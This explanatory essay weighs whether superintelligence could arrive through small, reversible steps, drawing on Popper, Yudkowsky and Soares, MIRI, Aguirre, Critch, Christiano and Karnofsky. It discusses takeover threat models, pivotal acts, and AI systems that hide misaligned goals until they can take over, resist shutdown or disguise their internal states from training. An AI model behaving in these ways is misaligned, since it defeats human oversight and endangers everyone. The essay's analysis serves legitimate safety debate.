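# Can the transition to superintelligence be made in small, reversible steps?

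## What a piecemeal change is, and what it needs to work

Superintelligence means artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans across all domains of thought. The period in which AI would climb from roughly human ability to far beyond it is called takeoff, and people who study the subject disagree about whether it would be fast or slow, smooth or abrupt. Societies usually adopt new and risky things a bit at a time. A regulator licenses a drug after trials and withdraws it if patients fall ill, and a city tries a traffic scheme in one district before extending it. Researchers also disagree about whether people can bring about superintelligence this way, in small steps that they can test and take back, or whether its arrival is by nature a single sweeping change that nobody can rehearse or reverse.

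A version of this question is older than AI. Karl Popper (1902–1994), an Austrian-born philosopher known mostly for his theory of science, argued during the Second World War that societies should reform themselves through limited changes whose effects people can check and correct. He called this piecemeal social engineering, as opposed to utopian or holistic engineering, which rebuilds society as a whole from a blueprint. Popper was writing about governments, but he was fairly exact about what goes wrong when people change everything at once, and from that we can work out what small changes need to succeed.

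### Popper's distinction

Popper set out the contrast in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), mainly in its ninth chapter, and in *The Poverty of Historicism*, first published as a series of articles in 1944 and 1945. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he thought of both works as his "war effort" against totalitarianism. He used "historicism" to mean the belief that history follows laws which reveal where it must end. He argued that nobody can foretell the course of a society, because what people know affects what they do, and nobody can know today what people will only discover tomorrow.

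Popper contrasted the historicist with the social engineer, who asks what an institution is for and whether it does its job. Cornelissen (2014), in *Politics between philosophy and polemics*, treats this as the primary division in Popper's thought and the split between utopian and piecemeal engineers as secondary. The utopian engineer is something of a hybrid, because he uses institutions as tools but takes his ends from the supposed direction of history. The piecemeal engineer leaves the ends to the citizens and asks only whether a measure serves them.

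The piecemeal engineer looks for "the greatest and most urgent evils of society" rather than its ultimate good (Popper, quoted in Alexander, 2024, *We can work it out*). He still needs blueprints, but only for single institutions. Popper's modest examples are health and unemployment insurance, arbitration courts, budgeting against depressions, and educational reform. People find it easier to agree on an evil than on an ideal, and easier to tell whether an evil has shrunk.

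Popper thought that people run experiments of this kind all the time. An insurer sells a new type of policy, a government brings in a sales tax, a grocer opens a shop, and each learns something about how people behave. The piecemeal engineer does the same thing more deliberately, "carefully comparing the results expected with the results achieved", in Popper's words (quoted in Econlib's *fine tuning policy*). The engineer also avoids reforms so large and tangled that he couldn't tell which cause had which effect.

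### The case against the blueprint

Popper argued, for several reasons, that the utopians' method defeats its own purpose. He did not accuse them of bad intentions, and he granted benevolence even to Plato, his main target in *The Open Society*.

One concerns power. Rebuilding a society inconveniences a great many people for a long time, and they will object, so the planner has to be able to overrule them. Popper wrote that the attempt "demands a strong centralized rule of a few", words that also appear in the essay *The Politics of Democracy*. This endangers liberty. It also endangers knowledge, because a ruler who silences complaints to keep the work going also silences the people who would have told him it was going wrong. Popper suggested that political power and social knowledge may be complementary, in the sense that a planner gains one at the expense of the other. Knowt's *Popper 1944*,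 a set of student notes on his text of that year, includes this remark.

Large projects also take a long time. Alexander's example is London's Elizabeth Line, a 42-kilometre railway that was first proposed in 1919, approved by Parliament in 2008 and opened in 2022. Rebuilding a whole society would take generations, so one strong ruler would have to hand the blueprint on to another. A successor who does not believe in it may tear down what his predecessor built and start on his own plan, and the first generation's hardship will have achieved nothing.

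Popper's third argument is that nobody has the knowledge a total plan would require, because all knowledge of facts rests on experience and nobody has enough experience of planning on that scale. Alexander objects that planners may lack the knowledge only because they have not tried hard enough to get it, in which case they should try. He still thinks Popper's conclusion holds, because people tried repeatedly and failed. His main case is the Soviet economy. If the plan called for 1,000 coffins in a district and only 800 people died, the workers made the other 200 anyway. Khrushchev complained in 1957 that sofas were getting bigger and chandeliers heavier, because officials measured success by the amount of raw material a factory used up. This is decent evidence that central planners struggle to get the knowledge they need, though it doesn't prove that nobody could ever get it, and Alexander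 doesn't claim that it does.

The last argument matters most for AI. Suppose a government changes the schools, the courts, the tax system and the ownership of land in the same few years, and crime then rises. Nobody can tell which change caused the rise, because nothing was left unchanged to compare with. Popper accepted that a holistic reform is an experiment in the sense that its outcome is uncertain, but he denied that it is a way of learning by comparing the expected result with the actual one. He added that people find it very hard to learn from very big mistakes, partly for this technical reason and partly for a moral one, because it is difficult to be critical of an action that has affected so many lives.

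He also described how a utopian plan can become impossible to test. When people turn out not to fit the new society, the utopian is tempted to mould them until they do. Their satisfaction is then no longer evidence for the plan, and the utopian can dismiss any dissatisfaction as a sign that the moulding is unfinished.

### Caution matters more than scale

According to the summary in Knowt, Popper held that piecemeal and holistic engineering differ less in how much they change than in caution and readiness for surprises. The piecemeal engineer keeps an open mind about how far reform should go, and may even try to change a constitution, while the holist has decided beforehand that complete reconstruction is possible and necessary. In practice the holist ends up improvising too, because large changes have large unexpected consequences that he has to patch as they appear. Popper called this "unplanned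 planning". The piecemeal engineer expects surprises and keeps his steps small enough that he can respond to them.

Popper also allowed that piecemeal methods might eventually change the class structure of a society. Many separate reforms could do that only if they pushed in the same direction, such as towards more equal incomes. So a series of reforms can share a general direction without becoming a utopian project, provided the reformers remain willing to change course when the results disappoint them. Alexander and Cornelissen doubt that the two methods are as distinct as Popper wanted. His point about caution is still helpful for the question about superintelligence, because it means that the size of the final change does not settle whether people can get there piecemeal.

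Two later ideas are often grouped with Popper's. In a 1959 article, *The Science of "Muddling Through"*, the American political scientist Charles Lindblom described how officials actually make policy. They compare a few options that differ slightly from what they already do, pick one that enough people can accept, and come back to the problem later, rather than listing all their goals and then searching for the best means. Lindblom thought this was mostly sensible. His officials take small steps, as Popper's engineer does, but they judge them differently. The engineer states what he expects and checks whether it happened, while for the officials the main sign of a good policy is that people agree on it, even if they want it for different reasons. In debates about AI, "muddling through" has come to mean getting by without any decisive solution or overall plan.

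The other idea is protopia, a word coined by Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, for a future that gets better little by little and never reaches a perfect end state. Kelly thinks new technology creates almost as many problems as benefits, but the small surplus of benefits adds up over the years. Popper would have liked the absence of a perfect end state. But protopia describes where things are heading and doesn't require anyone to test or reverse anything. Popper, who did not count on a surplus, told reformers to assume that every political move has drawbacks and to look for them.

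### Four conditions for correcting step by step

The following four conditions for Popper's method to work are a reconstruction from his arguments, as he did not list them himself. People can correct a change step by step if they can trace its effects, survive their errors, and undo what they did, and if someone remains who is able and willing to make the corrections.

The need to trace effects comes from the argument about changing everything at once. A contributor to Econlib compares piecemeal reform with the Porsche 911, which engineers have refined for some fifty years without redesigning it from scratch, and asks why social policy so seldom goes as well. Part of his answer is a distinction he takes from the writer David Epstein. In a "kind" learning environment, feedback is quick and accurate, and next year works like last year. In a "wicked" one, feedback is late, missing or misleading,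 and the rules shift. An extremely difficult task, such as a crewed flight to Mars, can still take place in a kind environment. A reformer therefore has to trace an effect to its cause and also needs the lesson to hold for the next step. If the thing under study changes its nature between steps, even an accurate lesson may be of little use.

Trial and error requires someone to survive each trial and make the next. Survival is the condition that Popper could mostly take for granted, because a badly designed tax does not end the society that levied it. He did think about limiting damage, most clearly when he proposed replacing the old question of who should rule with the question of how to organise institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers cannot do too much harm. Whether a step meets the survival condition depends on the worst it could do. A step that will probably have a slight effect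 but has a real chance of killing everyone fails, however small it looks.

People can survive an error without being able to undo it. Australia survived the release of the cane toad in 1935 but has never managed to get rid of the animal. With AI, taking a step very often means delegating, or giving an AI a task or decision that people used to handle. A hospital delegates when it lets a system read its scans. The step is reversible if the hospital can take the work back without too much expense or disruption, which depends on things like whether it still employs radiologists. Even if each step in a series is reversible on the day people take it, the series as a whole may not be, because later steps come to depend on earlier ones.

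The fourth condition concerns people and institutions. Popper defined democracies as "governments of which we can get rid without bloodshed", and he valued them more for letting people remove a failed ruler than for the wisdom of majorities. He also compared institutions to fortresses, which must be both well designed and properly manned. Ability is not enough, though, because accurate feedback does nothing if its recipient has no incentive to act on it, as an Econlib contributor points out. In a market, prices provide both the information and the incentive. But a ministry, or a company ahead of its rivals, may have all the information it needs and a strong incentive to ignore it.

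An ordinary reform, such as a new tax that parliament repeals after two bad years, meets all four conditions, which is probably why Popper saw little need to separate them. For superintelligence, the conditions need separate treatment because people who doubt that a piecemeal path exists do not all doubt the same one.

### A holistic plan and a holistic event

Popper attacked plans to redesign a whole society. A whole society can also change without anyone having decided that it should, which we can call a holistic event. The Industrial Revolution is the familiar example. Nobody planned it, and it changed work, family life, cities, war and government within a few generations.

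Popper knew about changes of this sort. He believed that most social institutions have grown without conscious design, and much of *The Open Society* is about one huge unplanned change, the breakdown of tribal life in ancient Greece and the slow, painful emergence of societies in which people question their own rules. The essay *Historical Laws* argues that industrial civilisation ties economic processes to political ones, and local processes to large-scale ones, so closely that an effective piecemeal reform affects the whole structure and threatens a fundamental change. If that is right, a reformer can be as cautious as Popper wished and still set off a holistic change.

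The claim about superintelligence is mainly a prediction of an event. It says that once AI far exceeds people in every domain, everything that depends on human thinking will change, whether or not anyone intended it. Two of Popper's four arguments, those about strong rulers and faithless successors, concern people who carry out a plan, so they don't apply to a change that nobody is directing. The other two apply almost unchanged. If AI alters the economy, politics, science and war in the same few years, people will have as little experience to go on as any utopian planner, and as little chance of tracing an effect to its cause. Popper therefore gives good reasons to dread a holistic event and to prefer a piecemeal path where there is one, but he doesn't show that there must be one.

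He would probably have distrusted the claim that superintelligence must arrive in one irreversible sweep, because it looks rather like the prophecies he wrote against. But he also showed how to put such a claim in a form people can examine. Any law of nature, he observed, can be stated as a claim that something cannot happen, such as "You can't carry water in a sieve." Social laws can take the same form, and one of his examples was that you cannot introduce agricultural tariffs and at the same time reduce the cost of living. Written this way, the claim about superintelligence becomes "You cannot reach superintelligence by small, reversible steps." Evidence can count for or against this version because it is a statement about what a method can do rather than a prophecy.

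### Three things the claim can mean

Even in this form the claim is ambiguous, and people on opposite sides of the debate are sometimes answering different versions of it.

The claim can mean that no piecemeal path is possible, because every route includes a step that people cannot test in advance or whose failure they would not survive. This is a very strong claim, since it covers even routes that nobody has thought of yet. A single sequence of steps in which all four conditions hold would refute it. People who accept the claim in this sense sometimes propose a pivotal act, a single decisive action that stops anyone from building a catastrophic AI. It would usually be taken by the first group to have powerful AI that does what it should.

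A weaker version is that a path exists but is not stable under competition. Each developer or state could test every step and retreat when something goes wrong, but any that did so would fall behind those that did not. This version requires only the fourth condition to fail, and the obstacle is incentives rather than technology. Agreements, laws or a change in who is ahead could remove it. The relevant evidence is also different, because it concerns what developers and governments do when caution puts them at a disadvantage.

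Finally, the claim can mean that no piecemeal path is enough for a good outcome. People might take small steps, correct their mistakes, avoid every disaster, and still reach a poor outcome. Econlib's example is American health care. In *We've Got You Covered*, Amy Finkelstein and Liran Einav describe how legislators met each problem with a new policy that brought its own problems, until the system resembled a house that an amateur keeps repairing on top of his earlier repairs. Those legislators may not have been doing what Popper recommended, since a piecemeal engineer is supposed to check results and withdraw what fails, not only add new policies. But the worry does not depend on that case. Fighting the most urgent evil at each step does not show where the steps are leading overall, which is why some philosophers want to add an intermediate goal, such as the state of society that William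 MacAskill calls viatopia. Someone who holds only this third view can accept that the steps are possible, and even that competitors would stick to them.

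## The view that one step must succeed the first time

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are the firmest critics of the idea that superintelligence can be reached in small, reversible steps. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that Soares now leads. Both agree that researchers have improved today's AI by trial and error. But they think every route to superintelligence contains one step at which trial and error stops working, because nobody would survive a failure to try again. Yudkowsky calls this step the first critical try, meaning the first use of an AI able to overpower humanity.

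He set out the argument in 2022 in "AGI Ruin", a long numbered list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can do, will kill everyone. The current version is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that he and Soares published in September 2025. The core of the argument has hardly changed, and it comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

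1. Below some level of ability, an AI that goes wrong does damage that people can survive, so they can study the failure and try again.
2. Above that level, an AI with the wrong goals would kill everyone, or would prevent anyone from correcting it.
3. People can test their safety methods only below that level, so the methods have to work above it without a trial.
4. Trial and error therefore ends at the point where people need it most.

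### Before and After

Yudkowsky and Soares call the two sides of the line Before and After. Before, an AI can neither kill everyone nor resist attempts to change its goals. After, it "must never try to kill us, because it would succeed", according to a definition from their book that readers quote and debate in the discussion of *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*. Alignment has to carry over from Before to After. The book's online *Resources for Chapter 10* describe alignment as the challenge of getting useful work out of a superintelligence reliably and without catastrophe.

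A method that works Before may fail After because an AI that has no chance of taking over has reason to behave well whatever its goals are. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of choosing a co-worker, Bob, as dictator of a country. The citizens could first make him mock dictator of a town and watch whether he abused his position. But Bob would know that the townspeople were watching and could still beat him up and refuse him the real job, so his good behaviour would reveal little about what he would do with an army. MIRI's *The Problem*, a 2025 introduction to the institute's case, adds that even fairly unintelligent people can lie low until an opportunity comes.

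Researchers might try to get around this by convincing an AI in the laboratory that it could take over, or by reading its internal states to find out what it would do. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that both would help someone who had a good theory of how such minds work, but they object that the theory would be untested on an AI that could actually take over. By the time an AI can do so, its mind may have changed a great deal, or it may have built successors that work differently from anything the researchers studied.

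Yudkowsky's later essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) gives several more examples from engineering. One is NASA's Mars Observer. Its engineers knew the relevant physics, had experience from earlier probes and could test equipment in vacuum chambers, but no test on Earth had reproduced the eleven months of flight. They lost contact with the probe three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked into the feed lines during the flight and exploded when the engine restarted.

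His other space example, the Viking 1 lander, is about undoing mistakes. Its designers built it to accept software updates by radio so that they could repair it from Earth. In 1982 they sent an update to protect the ageing battery, and it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive updates, so they could not correct the error. An off switch for AI has the same limitation. It protects people only against failures that leave the switch working, so it does not protect them against an AI that resists being switched off.

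These cases show that very careful engineers can fail at the first attempt, but not how likely failure is. Yudkowsky agrees that space probes often succeed, which he attributes to engineers starting from a design that should work according to well-understood science. The argument therefore also needs the claim, missing from the numbered premises, that people understand alignment badly. MIRI's reasons are that developers grow an AI by training rather than designing its parts, and that training rewards outward behaviour and cannot reliably install a chosen goal. Natural selection, for example, favoured people who ate well and produced people with a taste for sugar and fat, which they now satisfy with junk food. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also cites well-documented misbehaviour by current models, in laboratories and in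 ordinary use, as evidence that today's training does not produce AI that people could trust with the capacity to disempower them.

MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90 per cent if governments do not step in soon. This estimate depends much more on their low opinion of current alignment research than on there being only one try. Someone could accept all three premises and still give a far lower estimate.

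Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that nothing on his list was impossible in principle, and that researchers would work out which ideas were right if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. He said he would accept an AI that could do the necessary work with less than a fifty per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks humanity is not on course to achieve even this in the time it has.

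### The pivotal act

Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that one developer's success would not be enough, because suitable chips are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms. He expected that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to do it as well. A company that had made its own system safe, or kept it too weak to be dangerous, would have done nothing to stop them, and sooner or later somebody less careful would build an AI that kills everyone.

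He concluded that the first group with an aligned and powerful AI would have to use it for a pivotal act that stops everyone else from building an unaligned one. His stock example is to "burn all GPUs", the graphics processing units on which developers train and run most advanced AI. In this example, the AI would build microscopic machines to find and destroy the chips.

Yudkowsky does not advocate the act in this example. He thinks it would be a poor choice because the machines would have to operate in a complicated open environment and the AI in charge of them would be needlessly hard to align. He uses it partly because it would require a slightly more powerful AI than the real task would. He also believes that every known pivotal act is too far outside acceptable opinion to propose, so he picked one that he can honestly deny proposing.

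The example serves mainly to test whether other people's ideas for aligning AI would work on a system capable of shutting down all the GPUs in the world. Yudkowsky thinks that most clever-sounding ideas fail this test, because a system weak enough to be safe without alignment could not do the job, and one strong enough to do it would be unsafe unless aligned. He also denies that there is any "pivotal weak act" that a weak AI could safely carry out. The group's first use of a dangerous AI would therefore be on a task that affects the whole world. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, has proposed that many actors bring about the same change in safety through a pivotal process, which fits better with the view that the transition can go in steps.

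Even if others can still build a dangerous AI, it doesn't follow that somebody must stop them. An aligned AI that does research and runs factories might get so far ahead that a latecomer could not threaten it. For example, it could find the flaws in everyone's software first and build defences against engineered diseases. Nobody would then need to forbid anything. But people would have to trust the first AI with an enormous industrial expansion, which rival countries might find about as frightening as an attack on their chips. The pivotal act was meant for a worse situation, in which alignment is only good enough for one limited task.

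### Rule by a few

Popper warned that sweeping change demands the rule of a few, and his warning fits the pivotal act rather well. The few would be the staff of a company or a government project, acting on everyone else without asking them. Armies also use GPUs, so destroying another country's chips could be an act of war.

Enforcement would also have to last, because people who know how to make chips can make more of them. The group would have to keep watching, or set up an institution to do so. An institution that could find and stop every AI project on Earth for decades could also find and stop its critics. It would have to outlive its founders too, which again raises Popper's worry that successors may not share the original purpose.

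Advocates of a pivotal act want to remove one danger and leave nearly everything else alone, rather than impose a blueprint for society. This fits Popper's advice to reformers to fight the most urgent evil, though he would have disliked the method.

In response to the objection that no small group should have so much control over the future, Soares agreed that a competent worldwide collaboration would be much better. But he argued that because there isn't one, the task falls to whoever happens to be in a position to prevent the catastrophe, and that doing nothing would mean letting the world be destroyed. He added that committees, judging by how they work today, would not do the task well.

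Soares insisted, though, that ending the danger is different from deciding what comes afterwards. He said the group should stabilise the situation, then pass the larger questions to a process that leaves room for moral progress. It should not lock in its own values, or even those of all humanity today. To show why, he suggested imagining that the Romans had been able to fix their morals for all time.

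If the premises are true, this is a good answer to the charge that nobody has the right to act, since few people would prefer extinction to a rescue that lacked a mandate. It is less convincing about the handover. Soares expects the group to give up its power largely because of who he thinks would be in it. He believes that anyone competent enough to solve alignment would probably also see why they shouldn't rule, and that the serious researchers he knows already want to avoid ruling. Popper advised designing institutions on the assumption that rulers may be bad or incompetent, but Soares doesn't describe any way for outsiders to make the group keep its promise. That would be very hard to do once the group had used an AI to overpower every rival.

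### Declining to take the step

The same premises also support a different strategy: not taking the step at all. MIRI now calls for an effective worldwide ban on developing superintelligence until people know how to align it, and the book's *Resources for Chapter 13* describes a long global ban on advanced AI development as "the only real path forward".

Even people who think superintelligence cannot arrive in small steps accept that a ban on it could be introduced gradually. MIRI thinks governments should begin by creating an "off switch", meaning arrangements for shutting down the most advanced AI projects or imposing a general ban. Governments would identify the organisations involved, track the relevant hardware, confine advanced work to a limited number of monitored sites, and decide in advance who gives the order and how others carry it out. They could build all this before agreeing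 on a ban, and use it for smaller emergencies, such as AI systems that get stuck in a loop and slow down the internet. In *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, Yudkowsky and Soares present the numerical limits as guesses and allow that governments may prefer smaller steps that do not stop research yet.

In 2022 Yudkowsky dismissed the idea that people could simply decide not to build AGI. He wrote that restraint by the major developers would only postpone the deadline unless progress in both chips and software stopped worldwide. Three years later MIRI was asking for something very close to that worldwide stop. It had also stopped hoping that the right people might build superintelligence first. MIRI argues that anyone who builds a superintelligence with present methods would not control it, because "the ASI has you". The pivotal act required a small group with an AI that does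 as it should, which this argument rules out under present methods.

MIRI had changed its strategy almost completely while keeping nearly the same diagnosis. Its view of the public seems to have changed as well. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) recalls an ostensibly joking post from 1 April 2022 that announced "death with dignity" as MIRI's new strategy, on the grounds that humanity would not solve alignment or even try very hard. By the time of the book, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, MIRI believed that the public might be ready to rise up against AI if someone made the case without hedging.

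However, the halt would only postpone the first critical try. MIRI says that progress must stop "until ASI can be made alignable", and thinks the research could easily take several generations. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that a monitoring regime cannot last forever and that humanity will need some other way out. One of their suggestions is to make people more intelligent, so that they have a better chance of solving alignment. The people taking the step would then be better prepared, but it would still have to succeed the first time.

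In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) gives more attention to what people could build in the meantime. He describes AGI as a combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, each at or above the level of the most capable people. He would close the "gates" to systems that have all three and permit the rest, which he calls Tool AI, with increasing care as a system approaches the combination. For example, AlphaGo beat the world's best Go players but could do nothing else, and a bot that bids in auctions acts by itself but has very little scope.

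They are tools because people control them, and he describes this control in the chapter *Engineering the future*. People must make the important decisions, and where a system acts alone, its makers must guarantee limits on what it can do. He defines a guarantee as a probability that something will happen and a reason to believe that number, as engineers provide for other dangerous machinery. He hopes that developers will one day prove mathematically that a person can always shut a given system down. At present they can write such proofs only for quite short programs and simple properties.

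Aguirre would keep the gates closed by having governments measure the computing power used for AI and cap how much anyone may use to train or run a system. Governments would also make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine the three properties, and ask for stronger assurances of safety as systems become more capable. He thinks they could enforce the caps because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. The caps are his answer to Yudkowsky's point that one developer holding back does not stop the others.

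Aguirre admits that a world with only tools would wait longer for some cures. He argues that waiting is still better, because nearly everyone could enjoy the benefits later, whereas a rushed attempt might lose everything. He moves rather quickly past the people who would die in the meantime of diseases that faster AI might have cured, although he does acknowledge that the delay is a real loss. He is also unsure whether people could manage the tools themselves, and answers "a clear...maybe". His cautious optimism applies to systems about as powerful as the best ones of March 2025, and developers have since built much more powerful ones. Another difficulty is that autonomy comes in degrees and each increase is useful to somebody, so a company could approach the forbidden combination without ever deciding to build it.

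He does not rule out superintelligence. He writes that people may eventually choose to build systems that are less like tools, but only after they have the science and the institutions to do it safely. He calls that decision irreversible and thinks humanity as a whole should make it deliberately.

A halt or a cap avoids much of Popper's objection. Governments would agree on it openly, and voters could remove the people who run it. If it proved to be a mistake, governments could lift it and AI development could resume, with some years lost. Enforcement would still be a problem, because inspectors would need far-reaching powers for a long time, and one country outside the agreement might be enough to defeat it. Whether developers and states would stop when they stand to lose by it has to be judged from evidence about their behaviour.

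### The case against getting by

Most AI companies keep building, fix problems as they find them, and expect to use AI for much of the alignment work, rather than halting or pursuing a pivotal act. Joe Rogero's sequence of essays *Against Muddling Through* (2025) argues that this approach "predictably gets us all killed". The title uses Lindblom's phrase in its newer sense.

Rogero breaks his case into seven claims so that readers can say exactly which they reject. He argues that goodness is a smaller target than intelligence and harder to achieve than competence, and that today's language models are already badly misaligned. He thinks that progress in alignment does not compensate for growing capabilities, and that AI companies lack the tools to correct their course. He also doubts that "intent alignment", in which an AI tries to do what its operators want, makes sense. His most important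 claim for muddling through is that no AI will be smart enough to solve alignment yet too dumb to rebel. He therefore predicts that people will not get brilliant, docile AIs before they solve alignment.

If he is wrong about that claim, people could do much of the hardest work with AI that is not yet dangerous, and the first critical try would be a smaller step. The dispute over using AI to help align its successors is largely about whether there is a period when AI can do this work safely, and how long it would last. His other claims do not depend on this one. For example, the companies might lack the tools to correct their course today and still acquire them later.

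### Which premise carries the weight

Yudkowsky argues that if AI goes from being unable to overpower humanity to being able to, there must be a first time that it is able, even if the change takes ten years. Every earlier test will have been on an AI that did not have that option. A common reply is that AI will improve gradually, so there will be no single moment of danger and no single try. Yudkowsky does expect rapid gains, but his argument does not depend on them. He compares a gradual transition with the German invasion of France in 1940, when battalions came through the Ardennes one after another and the French still had no time to rebuild their defences between the first and the next.

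A gradual change may also make it harder to tell which step must succeed the first time. In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI companies to people climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings them five times as much money, except the top one, which makes the ladder explode and kills everyone. Nobody knows which rung is the top one.

A slow takeoff can make the steps smaller. If researchers study many generations of AI, each slightly more capable than the one before, the last one they can safely test may closely resemble the first dangerous one. The third premise, that methods must work above the line without a trial, remains true but becomes less alarming if the methods have worked on a long series of similar systems. A new environment is a reason for concern only if it differs in ways that matter. One reader of the *Non-review* gives the example of a machine built in America, which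 usually works in Australia even though it has never run there before.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had made a related complaint, which readers quote under *Irretrievability*. He accused Yudkowsky of moving between two claims, that people must get alignment right on the first critical try and that they can't learn anything about it beforehand. Yudkowsky says the second claim misrepresents his view. He says NASA learned a great deal from previous missions and the Mars Observer would have failed sooner without that knowledge, but it wasn't enough to prevent the failure.

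A sceptic who works on alignment, writing in the discussion of the *Non-review*, thinks that AI will eventually be so deeply embedded in the world's infrastructure that if all the systems turned malicious at once, they could cause damage as severe as human extinction. But he expects bad tendencies to grow over many generations of models and to cause visible, increasingly large failures long before then. Others reply that an AI clever enough to take over would also be clever enough not to reveal itself early, and that people could fix every failure they see and still miss hidden ones. The two sides largely agree that AI will reach the point where it could do such damage, but disagree about how much people can learn from the evidence available before then.

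Yudkowsky thinks it is obvious that the jump to a superintelligence that could really kill everyone must be much larger than the jump from NASA's test chambers to space, and that people understand the inside of an AI far less well than NASA understood space. His argument is persuasive about a single jump from today's AI to superintelligence, but less so about the long series of short jumps his critics have in mind. One of them comments under the essay that the disagreement is over how much carries over, and that nothing in the essay establishes the amount.

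Even people who take the idea of small steps seriously can think it a bad gamble. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* considers an AI that is fairly powerful and accepts correction in situations resembling its training, and asks whether careful researchers could improve it step by step until it accepted correction everywhere. The essay leaves this possibility open, but its author believes that trying to build a superintelligence of this kind would be reckless and would probably fail.

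## The view that the transition can be made in many steps

People who think superintelligence can arrive in many steps give different reasons. Some expect early, well-behaved AI to make the world safer for the systems that follow. Others put their hope in the number of institutions involved, the slow adoption of new technology, or luck. Several agree with much of Yudkowsky's diagnosis but doubt that everything has to depend on one action.

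### Shortening the dangerous period

Christiano thinks the idea of a pivotal act is misguided. In his view, aligned AI can gradually shorten the period in which an unaligned AI might take over. It can speed up alignment research and help people demonstrate the danger convincingly enough to change what developers and governments do. It can also use up what he calls "free energy", the opportunities that an unaligned AI would otherwise exploit to grow explosively. For example, if aligned systems already do most of the profitable work that AI can do, a rogue system will have fewer ways to earn money.

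One reader compared this with the hope of living indefinitely through medical progress. A patient doesn't need a cure for ageing, only a series of treatments that each keep her alive until the next is ready. But this fails if she dies before the next treatment arrives. The reader thought that Christiano's argument depends on the speed of takeoff. If AI went from human ability to far beyond it almost at once, people would need severe measures straight away. The reader asked whether any set of small measures could add up to enough in that case, and left the question open.

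This argument mainly supports survival, one of the four conditions for correcting a change step by step, because each improvement makes the next error less likely to be fatal. It assumes that people can trace effects, because somebody has to know which AIs are aligned before trusting them to guard networks or do alignment research.

### Many actors and no decisive event

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch (2022) agrees with Yudkowsky that humanity needs a large change of course, and that no AI weak enough to be safe could bring it about alone. He takes this as a reason why no single company, state or AI system should attempt it.

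Critch's example of a large change is an "AI immune system". The whole internet, including satellites and household devices, would become much harder to break into, and a worldwide network of emitters could use electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that seemed to be running a rogue AI. In a pivotal process, several companies would design and build the emitters, and various states would install them on their own territory. He asks readers to assume that the system would work, because his point is about who builds it.

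A company that planned to burn everyone's GPUs would frighten its rivals into racing to act first. It would also have to hire people willing to violate property laws and national borders, and its chief executive would have to worry that one of them might steal a copy of the AI. A group of states and companies that installed a defence gradually would cause less alarm, because they would not be changing the whole world at once. Critch claims that trying this would be safer and more practical, but does not predict that it would succeed.

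Yudkowsky replied that the immune system sounds gentler only because Critch left it vague. He said somebody would have to monitor every computer in the world and deal with the countries that refused. He asked what sort of violence Critch would use against them, and said he had chosen "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such measures are. Other readers raised technical problems. Software that can recognise a rogue AI would probably be complex and need frequent updates, so a very capable AI could probably hack it. One reader thought the emitters would amount to missiles with small warheads, so a false alarm might mean firing one into China or Russia.

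These are good objections to the example, but they don't show that large changes need to be made by a single actor. Many governments and health workers eradicated smallpox together, although it helped that nobody profited from the virus. Dividing the work also lets more people make corrections. A state could switch off emitters that misfired on its own territory while other states waited to find out why. Ensuring survival is harder, because a rogue AI may need only one badly defended region, and the system might be worth little until nearly everyone had joined.

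Another critic of pivotal acts doubted that a successful transition needs any decisive event, even a shared one. This critic compared AI safety to nuclear safety. Engineers make power stations safe by adding layers of protection throughout the plant, so that one failure doesn't lead to the next. They don't rely on a SWAT team to storm the control room, shoot everyone and shut the reactor down properly, even though that could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster. The critic suggested looking for "steering forces" that push developers in the right direction, such as profit, professional culture or a useful piece of theory. For example, developers might come to want alignment because aligned systems perform better. The critic thought such forces could become strong enough without any event that people recognised as important at the time, though the commercial incentive alone might not be enough.

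Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered that generalizations about complex systems are weak evidence about AI in particular, and that if AI is an exception, people who rely on the rule will die. He also thought that pivotal acts seem harder than other plans only because they are concrete enough for people to see the difficulties. Another participant was happy for people to drop the term "pivotal act" but wanted them to keep asking how a plan gets humanity out of the period of acute danger. Many measures that sound helpful might not do this, even if people carried out all of them.

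Steering forces would help with the fourth condition, since they give developers a reason to correct mistakes. But developers profit mostly from fixing faults that customers notice. An AI that behaved well only because it could not yet take over would sell just as well as an aligned one, so this argument depends on serious faults showing up early.

### Success by luck

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued in 2023 that people might avoid an AI takeover, though he does not expect them to handle AI well. He called this "success without dignity", in contrast to MIRI's "death with dignity". He put the chance of avoiding a takeover above ten per cent even if the field of AI safety hardly grew and nobody in it had a surprising insight.

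Karnofsky began with AIs that are roughly as capable as people. He thought aligning them might be easy or extremely hard. An AI that has learned from a huge amount of human writing may already have the concept of doing what a supervisor really wants, and a little more training might be enough to make it act on that concept. Developers could also train some AIs to argue as strongly as they can that other AIs are dangerous. They could search for situations in which a system misbehaves and train it to behave better in them, or train it on its own internal states. Training on internal states might only teach an AI to disguise them, but Karnofsky thought disguising them could be too difficult for a system of about human ability.

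If this went well, aligned AIs could greatly outnumber misaligned ones and do a lot of research. They might find a cheap way to align much stronger systems, or demonstrate the danger clearly enough to persuade governments to set and enforce standards. They might also become so good at patching security flaws that people could contain even very capable AIs. Karnofsky thought that one such result might be enough, so alignment research would not have to keep up with the rest of AI research for long.

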